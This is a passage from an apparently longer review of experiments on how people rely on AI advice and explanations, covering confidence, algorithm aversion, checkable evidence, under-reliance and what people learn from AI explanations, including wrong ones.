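People became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which didn't improve their accuracy further. The added confidence could be harmful, because confident people are harder to correct. When participants' first answers differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time if they had been least confident and 35.9% of the time if they had been most confident. However, the rise in confidence was small, and some of it may have come from looking at the puzzle again, since nobody answered a third time without seeing an explanation.

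Cohen and colleagues then gave ten puzzles each to five groups of 20 people. People without AI were right 24.6% of the time. Those who saw the AI's answer, with or without further information, were right 53.5% to 60.5% of the time, and the differences between the kinds of information were not statistically significant.

The AI was wrong on four of the ten puzzles. People who saw written rationales replaced its wrong answer with the correct one 16.2% of the time (13 of 80 answers), compared with 37.5% (30 of 80) for people who saw the probability the AI gave to each option. These counts are small, and the test across all the groups with AI help narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.055).

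The comparison also calls for caution because the group with rationales got its answers from Claude, while the group with probabilities got them from DCNet. The researchers chose the puzzles separately for each group so that the AI would always be right on six and wrong on four. People in the two groups may therefore have faced different mistakes, and DCNet's may have been easier to spot.

An earlier version of the paper drew stronger conclusions from these experiments. It described a "persuasion paradox", in which explanations increase people's confidence and reliance without improving their decisions, and it presented written rationales as worse than probabilities for the visual puzzles. The current version reports the same difference but adds that it was not statistically significant.

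The second task used logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Four groups of 20 people answered ten questions each, and the AI, ChatGPT-5, again got six right.

| | Accepted the AI's right answers | Corrected its wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With an expert's rationale | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
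| With the AI's rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who read the AI's rationales accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were also the only group to do better than the AI, which scored 60%. In most of the experiments described so far, by contrast, explanations that made people accept more right advice also made them accept more wrong advice.

The gain in accuracy is large enough to be convincing even with groups of 20, although it depends on only ten questions. The evidence that rationales helped people correct errors is weaker. The paper prints the same test result for error correction as for overall accuracy, probably by mistake in copying, so the true result for one of them is unknown. People who saw rationales corrected 38 of 80 answers, compared with 22 of 80 in the group that saw only the AI's answer.

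In the earlier version, Cohen and colleagues suggested that written rationales suit verbal questions, whereas someone solving a visual puzzle has to translate the words back into shapes. This fits the maze results, where written directions failed. But heatmaps are visual, and they did not help with the visual puzzles either. They do not show the rule that makes the answer correct, so the solver has nothing to test.

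Seeing a rationale for every option may also have helped participants catch errors. The researchers asked ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences about each of the four options, so a participant who doubted the AI's choice could compare its reasoning across all four and might find that its case against another option was weak. No group saw a rationale for the chosen option alone, so the experiment cannot show how much this helped.

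Probabilities may have been less useful for the logic questions because ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to its answer whether it was right or wrong. DCNet's probabilities for the visual puzzles followed its accuracy more closely, but people did not make full use of them. Cohen and colleagues calculated that the group with probabilities would have scored 69.5%, not 60.5%, if they had accepted the AI's answer whenever its probability was more than 10 points above the next highest and otherwise kept their own.

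### Evidence beside the answer

A written claim is easier to check when the evidence is close at hand. In Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, which included the windmill claim, participants could open the two source documents in the same window as the AI's verdict. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In an earlier experiment with links to outside sources, people clicked at least one link only 22% to 28% of the time. Convenience probably explains part of the difference, but Warren and colleagues' participants also had no task other than judging the verdicts.

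When Warren and colleagues watched a few people try an early version of the task, the participants read the documents, made up their own minds about the claim and paid little attention to the AI's verdict. The researchers therefore set a limit of five minutes per claim and asked participants whether they would use the AI's prediction, instead of whether the claim was true. People with unlimited time and good documents may not need the AI's explanation.

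In the final experiment, people used explanations partly in place of the documents. Among people without an explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 57% of those who read reasons for the verdict and 55% of those who read reasons for the AI's uncertainty. Yet all three groups were about equally good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, as the gap in the last column shows.

| | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Gap |
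|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points |

Explanations may have saved people some reading without making their judgement worse. They included passages from the documents, so a reader could see which part of the evidence mattered, and some participants reported noticing flaws in the AI's logic that way. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause over-reliance when people have access to evidence. Their experiment is consistent with that conclusion but does not establish it, because every group had the evidence. A group with explanations but no documents would have shown whether having the documents prevented over-reliance.

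Sometimes the evidence people need to check an explanation is in the question itself. For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) recorded quiz games in which 23 experienced players formed teams with AI systems. In one part of the game, the players agreed on an answer and then saw answers from two AIs, each with a confidence figure and an explanation. They could then keep or change their answer. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question.

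In one game, two AIs advised the players. One agreed with the players' first answer, with 95% confidence. The other gave a different answer with 80% confidence, but its explanation cited the text of the question. The players found the citation more convincing, changed their answer and were right. They could check the citation quickly because they had the question in front of them.

The 12% figure comes from observing games, not from randomly varying the explanations, so the systems that cited clues may also have been the better systems, or may have cited them mainly on easier questions. Explanations also seem to have decided few cases. When teams revised an answer, an observer attributed 54.8% of the decisions to agreement between AIs and only 4.4% to explanations.

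Gor and colleagues also compared the features of explanations that led players to choose an AI's answer with the features that predicted a correct answer. The strongest predictor of a correct answer was a language model's rating of how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question. Players' choices depended more on superficial features, such as quotations and wording similar to the question's. Only the use of evidence was among the six strongest predictors of both correctness and players' choices. Players may therefore have taken a quotation by itself as a good sign, but an AI can easily quote a clue that does not support its answer.

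### When a mistake would cost more

People solving the mazes accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more money. But *Higher Stakes, Healthier Trust?* (Johnson, 2025) found the opposite in a simulated medical task. Participants diagnosed X-rays of invented animals built from blocks. An animal counted as sick if it had at least two of four symptoms. The 52 participants whose results Johnson analysed diagnosed 40 X-rays alone, then did the same 40 again with recommendations from an AI. The AI was right on 28 of them.

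In the low-stakes group, the disease was mild and the largest bonus for accuracy was £1.50. In the high-stakes group, the disease was fatal if untreated, a false diagnosis led to distressing treatment, and the bonus could reach £4.50. People in the high-stakes group took longer over their decisions but accepted more of the AI's wrong recommendations. This is surprising because copying the AI would have made them 70% accurate, which was too low for their bonus, which started at 75%. The low-stakes bonus started at 60%, so copying the AI would have earned that group some money.

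Extra effort may have been more useful in the mazes, which could explain the different results. Someone who spends longer on a maze can trace the route and find out for certain whether the AI is wrong, but more time on an X-ray may not settle whether a spine is bent enough to count as a symptom. With more to lose, a person who is still unsure may feel safer agreeing with the AI. Johnson's participants saw recommendations without explanations, so the experiment does not test whether something easier to check would have helped them use the extra time. The groups were also small, with 24 and 28 people, and because they differed in both the story and the bonus, it is unclear which of these changed people's behaviour.

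### What makes an explanation checkable

An explanation can expose an error only if it looks noticeably different when the answer is wrong. For example, readers can see that a route crosses a wall, multiply factors to check their product, or look for a quotation in its source. Highlighted words don't allow this kind of check. If an AI highlights "university" to explain its guess about someone's job, the highlight looks the same whether the person is a professor or a surgeon.

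The reader also needs something to compare the explanation with. A dermatologist may be able to check a rationale that cites a mole's uneven shape, but a lay person may not. Zhang and colleagues mention a system that explains its heart diagnoses with diagrams of murmurs, the kind clinicians already use. A doctor can compare such a diagram with what they hear through a stethoscope, but a list of the numbers that most influenced the system would give them much less to compare.

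Even accurate checking does little good if the reader doesn't check the step where the AI went wrong. Suppose each of an AI's explanations contains four facts that the reader can look up and one inference that only a specialist can judge. If 80% of the AI's errors are in the inference, a reader who checks every fact will catch at most 20% of the errors.

Some correct answers can't be checked quickly, however well an AI explains them. To show that 8,053 is prime, the AI could list the remainders from dividing it by each of the 24 primes up to its square root. A reader who repeated two or three of those divisions would probably notice if the AI had invented the whole list, but could easily miss a single error.

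## Why people reject good advice and ignore useful explanations

Readers who can't check an explanation may also reject a correct answer. In Berger and colleagues' data, people who disagreed with a correct AI kept their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. Some of this reluctance is unrelated to the advice coming from an AI.

### Giving any adviser too little weight

In *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000), Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger asked people to estimate the dates of historical events, showed them someone else's estimate and let them answer again. Researchers measure the weight a person gives such advice as the fraction of the distance they move towards it. Someone who guesses 1900, sees 1940 and settles on 1912 has moved 12 years out of 40, a weight of 0.3. Participants consistently gave their own estimates more weight than the adviser's. Yaniv and Kleinberger suggest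 this is because people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's. If so, explanations should make people take more advice, as they did in most of the experiments described earlier.

Discounting advice does little harm when the adviser is no better than the person receiving it. Suppose both make independent errors that average zero, and the squared error of each averages 100. If the person gives the advice weight *w* and their own estimate weight 1 − *w*, the average squared error of the final estimate is (1 − *w*)² × 100 + *w*² × 100. The best weight is 0.5, which gives 50, but a weight of 0.3 still gives 58. Now suppose the adviser's squared error averages only 25. The best weight is then 0.8, which gives 20, while a weight of 0.3 gives about 51, so a person who still uses 0.3 misses nearly 40% of the possible improvement.

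In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues had participants screen X-ray images with simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Participants often failed to use the advice of either. An experiment that offers only an AI's advice therefore cannot show whether people reject it because it comes from an AI.

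### Losing confidence in an algorithm after a mistake

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In several of the paper's experiments, participants used information from business students' applications to forecast how well the students would do. Some participants first saw how an algorithm's forecasts compared with the real results, some saw how a human's compared, and others saw both or neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the algorithm's or the human's further forecasts.

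In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lost confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human who had made the same mistake. People who had seen the algorithm's forecasts were less confident in it, and less likely to choose it over a human, than people who had not. This was true even when they had seen it outperform the human.

People may reject good advice from a machine because they expect machines to be nearly perfect. A person who thinks that a machine either works or is broken will treat one mistake as a sign that it is broken. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that a machine works and errs 1% of the time, and a 10% chance that it is faulty and errs 30% of the time. They expect a mistake in about 4% of cases. If they update by Bayes' rule, one mistake makes them 77% sure that the machine is faulty, and they now expect mistakes in 23% of cases.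 Suppose they think a human adviser is equally likely to err 10% or 20% of the time. One mistake by the human raises the error rate they expect only from 15% to about 17%. They would now prefer the human, even if the machine really errs 10% of the time and the human 15%.

Someone who stops using a machine after its first mistake is reasoning correctly from a bad starting assumption. They may never see the longer record, which would show that the machine makes fewer mistakes than the human.

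Participants also told Dietvorst and colleagues that people were better than the algorithm at learning from mistakes and noticing exceptional candidates. People often do have these advantages over a fixed formula, which is a reason to be more forgiving of a human's error. But this does not justify choosing the human when the algorithm has made better forecasts and the human has shown no sign of catching up.

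In a later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same researchers found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. This suggests that expecting perfection is not the only cause of people's aversion to algorithms. A small adjustment cannot correct a large error, so people also seem to value having some influence over the result.

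### When people prefer the algorithm

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite preference in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants estimated things such as a person's weight from a photograph or a song's future chart position. The researchers then gave them all the same advice, but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from another person. Participants moved their estimates further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. When Logg and colleagues asked other researchers to predict the result, most expected participants to rely less on the algorithm.

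The two sets of experiments differ in ways that could explain this. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and Dietvorst's participants were more willing to use an algorithm if they had not seen its forecasts. Logg's participants could also move part of the way towards the advice, whereas Dietvorst's had to stake their pay entirely on one forecaster. Someone who would give an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.4 and a person's advice 0.3 will look appreciative of algorithms in Logg's design, but averse to them in Dietvorst's if the alternative is their own judgement.

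Logg and colleagues tested some of these conditions and found that the preference for the algorithm weakened when people chose between its estimate and their own. It disappeared among national security professionals who made forecasts as part of their work. These professionals discounted the algorithm's advice and were less accurate as a result.

Trust also depends on the task. In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019), Castelo, Bos and Lehmann found that people trusted algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective, such as recommending a romantic partner, than for those that seemed objective, such as analysing data. So it makes little sense to call people generally averse to algorithms or generally fond of them.

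### Whether the aversion persists with chatbots

People still have some aversion to advice they know comes from AI, even though chatbots write fluently about almost anything, including the subjective matters on which people used to distrust algorithms. In 2024, Moritz Reis and colleagues showed 2,280 people the same medical advice and said it came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor using AI. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they thought AI was involved, and said they were less willing to follow it.

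These ratings were of advice to imaginary patients, and people may behave differently from how they rate. When Shaw and Nave's participants chose to consult a chatbot, they nearly always followed its correct answers. They had no human adviser for comparison, but their behaviour is hard to reconcile with a general refusal to take a machine's advice.

Chatbot users may also not see the kind of errors that caused the aversion in Dietvorst's experiments. His participants saw the right answer after each forecast, but someone who asks a chatbot about history or medicine may never learn that the reply was wrong. If this is right, we would expect people to distrust chatbots most in work such as programming, where errors soon become visible, and least where errors stay hidden. That would be a poor way to distribute trust, because users are least able to correct errors they don't notice.

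*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) suggests that showing an AI's reasoning can overcome people's reluctance to trust it but also lead them to use less of what only they know. Participants assessed job candidates alone and then again after seeing an AI's recommendation with no reasoning, brief reasoning or extensive reasoning. In part of the experiment, they also had information about a candidate's personality that the AI lacked. Someone with such information needs to take the AI's advice and still adjust it.

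### Telling people why an aid might err

If people stop using a machine because they cannot understand its mistakes, explaining the mistakes might restore their trust. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) tested this in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, which reports three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army base, and decided whether each showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave an answer for each slide.

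The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they came to distrust it even when it was reliable, which fits the idea that people expect machines to be nearly perfect. Students trusted and relied on the aid more if the researchers told them why it might make mistakes. It looked for human shapes, and shadows or other parts of the landscape can resemble them.

The explanation also increased trust in aids that did not deserve it. This makes sense because the students learned what kind of mistake the aid could make but not how often it made one. The same explanation applies to an aid that mistakes a shadow for a soldier once in 100 slides and to one that does so 40 times. Knowing the cause makes a mistake look like a limited and understandable weakness, when it might otherwise suggest that the whole machine is broken.

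A student could use the explanation better by looking for misleading shadows on each slide. If the aid reported a soldier beside a tree whose shadow looked like a person, the student could doubt that answer while still accepting the aid's answers on open ground. This would help the student tell the aid's correct answers from its mistakes, as well as restore trust. But Dzindolet and colleagues' main results concern overall trust and reliance, so they do not show that students did this.

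### Disappointing grades and detailed explanations

More detailed explanations do not always increase trust. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied 103 people who had written an essay for a free online course. Other students graded each essay, and an algorithm adjusted the result for graders who were unusually harsh, generous or inaccurate. Everyone saw the adjusted grade. With low transparency, they were told only that it came from their peers. With medium transparency, they also read how the algorithm adjusted the grade to correct for easy and harsh graders. With high transparency, they also saw the individual grades before adjustment.

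Learners then answered questions about how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers. Kizilcec combined the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. Learners had also graded their own essays, and he counted them as disappointed if the grade they gave themselves was more than two points above the one they received.

| | Low transparency | Medium transparency | High transparency |
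|---|---|---|---|
| Disappointed learners | 3.02 | 3.72 | 2.77 |
| Other learners | 4.18 | 3.70 | 3.89 |

Disappointed learners trusted the grading much less than other learners did when they had the least or the most information, but there was no gap with the medium explanation. Kizilcec concludes that explaining the procedure restores trust among people who get a bad result, but that too much information removes this benefit. Learners who got roughly what they expected had less reason to examine the explanation.

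The support for this conclusion is not clear-cut. The gap closed between low and medium transparency because disappointed learners scored 0.70 points higher and the others scored 0.48 points lower. Kizilcec attributes no importance to the drop, which could be due to chance in groups this small, but so could the rise. The test comparing the gaps across all three levels was statistically significant (*p* = 0.035), so the gap probably varied, but the test doesn't show which group caused this.

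High transparency also showed learners the individual peer grades. A learner who sees that two of three peers gave a high grade may wonder why the final grade is low. Kizilcec suggests that the individual grades either confused people or drew their attention back to the disappointing result. A longer explanation of the procedure alone might not have had the same effect. The experiment measured trust but did not establish which grades were fair, so the loss of trust may sometimes have been justified.

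### Explanations that conflict with the reader's own theory

People may accept an unexplained answer and then reject it once they see the reasons. They can compare those reasons with their own ideas about the subject, and a surprising reason can make a correct answer seem wrong.

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, so the odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1. Its explanation for one answer cites a factor the reader considers irrelevant. The reader assumes that such an explanation would accompany 30% of wrong answers but only 10% of right ones, a likelihood ratio of one-third. The odds fall to 4 to 3, and the reader is only 57% sure of the answer. But if the AI cites this factor equally often when it is right and when it is wrong, the reader should have stayed at 80%. A reader who takes fluency as evidence that an answer is right makes the opposite mistake.

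People also have expectations about how complex a good algorithm should be. Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (*The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, 2021) gave participants identical advice from algorithms of different complexity and varied how much they revealed about each one. When people learned how an algorithm worked and thought it too simple for the task, they used its advice much less. Thinking it too complex had no significant effect. Simple methods can be very accurate, so revealing how one works can lead people to reject good advice because the method seems too simple.

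But people are sometimes right to distrust a surprising explanation. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a program that learned to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One of its rules was that patients with asthma were at lower risk. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the asthma patients in the data had died less often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A doctor would have been right not to use the rule to decide who could safely go home, even though it correctly described which patients survived.

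When an explanation conflicts with a reader's theory, either one could be wrong, so the conflict is a reason to investigate. A reader who rejects the advice at once skips that investigation.

### Choosing not to see an explanation

People can also decline an explanation because they would rather not know what is in it. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, asked participants to act as loan officers for a private American lender deciding on real loans of $10,000. For each pair of unemployed borrowers, they could approve both loans or only the one an AI recommended. Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough*, reports that the study had 2,512 participants and that the AI estimated one borrower's risk of default at below 10% and the other's at above 90%.

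Chan randomly varied how participants were paid. Some received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others received $1.00 only if the loan was repaid, according to Altiorem's summary of the study, *Preference for explainable AI*. The second group had more reason to follow the AI, but an explanation could make following it uncomfortable by revealing that the AI had counted a borrower's race or gender against them.

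The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants who had the choice looked at the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% looked at the explanation. People whose pay depended on repayment were more likely to look at the scores and less likely to look at the explanation. Altiorem reports that they were 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. The difference was about 10 points in a condition that drew attention to checking for fairness.

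These people might have thought that an explanation would not help them earn more. Chan (2025) planned a test of this in his preregistration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*. For some participants, he replaced the borrowers' race and gender with a trivial detail, whether their phone number was odd or even. An explanation in this version was no more useful for earning a bonus, but it could no longer reveal discrimination. The difference between the two payment groups almost vanished, which is good evidence that people were specifically avoiding uncomfortable information.

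However, most people who skipped the explanations probably had other reasons. A difference of 9 or 10 points is much smaller than the 55% who declined to look, and many of them had no money at stake in the AI being right. They may have been in a hurry or thought the scores were enough.

When explanations revealed that race and gender had raised a borrower's estimated risk, participants were 7.4 points more likely to approve both loans. Altiorem reports that changes in perceived AI accuracy did not explain this. Counting these overrides as ordinary under-reliance would therefore be misleading, because participants could believe the AI was right about who would repay and still think it wrong to act on its advice.

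Chan let participants reduce the earnings of others as punishment for accepting a biased recommendation. The reductions were 51% larger for those who had chosen not to find out about the bias.

### Undervaluing a useful explanation

In a second experiment, Chan removed the question of fairness and found that people still undervalued explanations. The task was to predict whether a past borrower had repaid a loan. An AI had labelled the loan "high risk", and the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the unemployment was the reason for the label.

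They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the label is equally likely to come from the employment gap or from heavy debts.

- If participants know nothing about the studies, they expect the loan to fail either way, with a 10% chance of repayment. An explanation would not change their prediction, so it is worth nothing to them.
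- If they know about the studies, they expect an 80% chance of repayment when the label came from the gap and 10% when it came from debts. Without an explanation, the average chance is 45%, so they predict default and are right 55% of the time. With one, they can predict repayment in the first case and default in the second, and are right 85% of the time.

The private information raises the accuracy gained from the explanation from zero to 30 percentage points. Yet after receiving this information, Chan's participants were willing to pay 25.6% less for the explanation. They may have felt they now knew enough about the borrower and needed the explanation less. When Chan took them through the logic step by step, the amount they would pay rose by 23.7%.

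This matters because people working with an AI are often most useful when they have information it lacks. A loan officer who knows why an applicant stopped working needs to find out whether the AI has counted being out of work against the applicant. Without the explanation, she can only guess how much to adjust the AI's estimate. The experiment tested only one kind of private information, though, and its participants were not professional lenders, who might learn from experience which explanations are worth having.

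### What rejecting good advice costs

Under-reliance causes a larger share of people's mistakes as AI systems improve. In the earlier example, people accepted 70% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice. If the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, they reject 24 right answers and accept 8 wrong ones. If it is right in 95 cases and their behavior doesn't change, they reject 28.5 right answers and accept 2 wrong ones. Their correct decisions rise only from 68 to 69.5, even though the AI gives 15 more right answers.

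Businesses show signs of such losses. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* cites Sanders and Manrodt's survey of 240 firms, which found that many did not use algorithms for forecasting and that those that did made fewer errors. The comparison does not prove that algorithms caused the difference, since firms that use them may also have better data and more skilled staff.

In 2024, Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases with either their usual reference sources or those sources plus GPT-4. Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Access to GPT-4 therefore helped the doctors very little, even though GPT-4 working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

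Some of that loss may have come from how the doctors used GPT-4. The researchers gave it the whole case with a carefully written prompt, while the doctors asked their own questions and may not always have received its best answer. An experiment with radiologists avoided this problem by showing the AI's prediction beside the X-ray. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal et al., 2023) found that the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. The predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was confident but made them worse when it was uncertain.

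Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' answers with those obtained using Bayes' rule and found that the radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own judgment, although both were based on the same image. Resistance like that of Xu and colleagues' physicians protects patients when an AI is wrong, but here it made the radiologists less accurate. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, unless radiologists stop making these mistakes, it would usually be better to give each case to either the AI or a radiologist than to have them work together.

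## What people learn from AI explanations, including the wrong ones

Most experiments on AI explanations measure the decisions people make while they can see the advice, but an explanation can also change what people know afterwards. The people with the most to learn from an explanation are often the least able to tell whether it is wrong. Someone who cannot recognise a Georgian house could learn from an explanation that such houses are usually symmetrical, with evenly spaced windows, but would probably believe just as readily that they have curving, plant-like ornament, which is typical of Art Nouveau. An architect would already know the first claim and would reject the second.

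A person can copy an AI's answers without learning anything, so researchers who study learning test people again without the AI.

### Explanations without a recommendation

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) studied what people learned about food from a simulated AI. Participants saw two meals and chose the one with more fat, protein, carbohydrate or fibre. Each question depended on a single fact, for example that avocados contain a lot of fat. Every fact came up three times in a shuffled quiz, first to measure what participants already knew, then with some kind of help, and finally to measure what they had learned. The AI was always right, although the researchers told participants it might not be.

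The learning score in the table is the share of the possible improvement that people made. Someone who goes from 50% to 75% correct scores 0.5, having made half of the possible improvement. Each row is a separate experiment, in which the same people also answered some questions without AI and were told only whether they were right.

| What the AI showed | People | Learning with the AI | Learning with only "right" or "wrong" |
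|---|---|---|---|
| A recommendation and an explanation | 251 | 0.206 | 0.189 |
| The same, after people had answered | 268 | 0.121 | 0.157 |
| An explanation only | 221 | 0.342 | 0.138 |

All three kinds of help improved people's answers at the time, but only the explanation without a recommendation led to clear learning. People who read a sentence about avocados had to notice which plate had avocado on it before they could use the sentence to answer the question. With a recommendation on the screen, they could skip that step. Gajos and Mamykina repeated the last experiment with new participants and reached the same conclusions.

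More surprisingly, people learned little when they answered first and then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation. People did learn from the same explanations, scoring 0.320 to 0.354, when they answered first and then saw the explanation with a definite statement that their answer was right or wrong. People may look harder for a reason once they know they made a mistake. When a fallible AI recommends a different answer, they can't be sure whether they or the AI is wrong.

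The comparison between explanations alone and explanations with a recommendation is indirect, because no experiment included both. Arrows on the screen also pointed to the explanation when it appeared alone and to the AI's answer otherwise, which may have drawn more attention to explanations shown alone. And because the AI was always right, the experiments don't show what people learn from wrong explanations. People who have to work out an answer from a false statement might learn that statement just as well as a true one.

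### Explaining why a likely answer is wrong

People can also learn from an explanation that comes with a recommendation, if it addresses the mistake they were likely to make. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) asked 628 people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. Participants did this on their own for five characters, then with or without AI help for 14, then on their own for five more.

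An ordinary explanation gave reasons for the AI's choice of exercise. A contrastive explanation compared that choice with the exercise lay people would probably pick, which the researchers predicted from other people's answers. For a character who wanted to lose weight, the contrastive explanation might be that running is better than pilates because only running is a cardio exercise.

On the last five characters, after adjusting for how well people did at the start, those who had seen contrastive explanations chose correctly 47% of the time, compared with 39% for ordinary explanations and 32% for no AI. The gain over ordinary explanations is about a third of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.35), or 0.4 more correct answers out of five. When the explanation compared the AI's choice with a random exercise instead of a predicted one, people scored 41%. That is closer to the result for ordinary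 explanations, but the difference between 41% and 47% could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09). The experiment is therefore better evidence that contrastive explanations help than that they have to predict the reader's misconception.

Contrastive explanations did not make people better at noticing the AI's errors. People followed wrong recommendations 58% of the time with either kind of explanation. Buçinca and colleagues had designed the errors to be tempting. When the AI was wrong, it recommended the exercise that lay people tended to choose, and the contrastive explanation supported this common misconception by comparing the exercise with something even worse. For the characters the AI got wrong, people with AI help were right only 14% of the time, half as often as people without it. They probably still learned something useful overall because the AI was right about the other ten characters.

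Participants could not tell how much they had learned. How competent they felt was unrelated to how much they improved.

### Wrong explanations for right answers

Suppose an AI correctly calls a building Art Deco but gives a false reason. The person gets this building right, but may learn the false reason and misclassify the next one. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues call this a misinformation effect in *Don't be Fooled* (2024). The term comes from research in which misleading information distorted people's memory of an event.

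In the experiment, 160 people in four groups of 40 had to tell Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian buildings apart. Participants classified six photographs alone, 12 with the help assigned to their group, and six more alone. They then described each style in their own words, and a language model graded the descriptions. The AI's classifications were always right, but one group saw explanations that cited features of the wrong style.

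| | Accuracy on the 12 photographs | Accuracy alone afterwards | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Classification only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| With a correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| With a wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

People who had seen wrong explanations later scored 9.2 points lower than people who had seen correct ones, a difference of about half a photograph out of six. The paper treats this difference as significant, but after correction for multiple comparisons it does not meet the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.085). The group with wrong explanations did about as well as the group with classifications only, and 12 points better than the group without AI. The wrong explanations seem to have deprived people of the benefit of a good explanation without leaving them worse off than if they had never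 used the AI. People can learn a good deal about a style from twelve correctly labelled photographs, even when the explanations beside them are wrong.

Once the AI was gone, accuracy fell by 22.7 points in this group and by 22.5 points in the group that saw only classifications. Spitzer and colleagues also emphasise that this group's fall was the largest, but it is no evidence that the explanations did harm, because any group that loses help from an AI that is always right will do worse.

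The written descriptions are better evidence. People who had seen wrong explanations described the styles less accurately than those who had seen only classifications (*p* = 0.046), although they classified buildings about as well. Some of them may have been choosing the right style for the wrong reason. While participants had the AI's help, they could open an accurate description of the styles at any time. In everyday use, a wrong explanation often supports a wrong answer and comes without an accurate description, so people may learn more false information from it.

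### What students can do when the AI is gone

Trials of AI tutoring cover more realistic lessons. In 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported that Turkish high school students who had practised maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 17% worse on a later exam, taken without the chatbot, than students who had practised without AI. A version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions largely avoided this harm.

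AI help can also improve students' homework without improving their learning. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), researchers randomly gave 75 of 153 students in a mathematical proof course early access to AI help. During that period, these students scored 2.56 points higher on homework than the others. On a midterm exam without AI, they averaged 70.0 and the others averaged 71.5, a difference that was not significant.

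Students can do better, though, even with an ordinary chatbot. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Some were allowed to use AI while they studied, but nobody was allowed to use it in the tests. In a test straight afterwards, students who had been given access scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, although this difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.068). Cheating may explain some of the immediate gain, about a fifth by Contractor and Reyes's estimate, because students with access broke the test rules more often. Contractor and Reyes found no cheating in the second test.

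How students used the chatbot seems to matter. Most asked it to explain concepts, and their gains lasted. Students who had it write for them handed in better essays at first but had lost that advantage a week later. This fits Gajos and Mamykina's results, because a student who asks for an explanation still has to write the essay. But only 9% of the AI users, probably fewer than ten people, relied on it mainly to do the work, and students chose how to use it. Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain from AI of 0.19 standard deviations (interval 0.08 to 0.29) across 14 other studies, so the Turkish result is not typical.

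AI systems designed for teaching also compare well with people. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), 165 pupils in British secondary schools worked on maths with either human tutors or Google's LearnLM under human supervision. Those with LearnLM solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for those with human tutors alone. *StudentBench* (2026) found equivalent gains from an hour of AI or human tutoring for the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), pupils who revised science with an AI tutor did better than those who revised as usual (*g* = 0.33). However, 33% of the comparison group and 28% of the AI group did not take the final test, so the remaining pupils in the two groups may not have been comparable.

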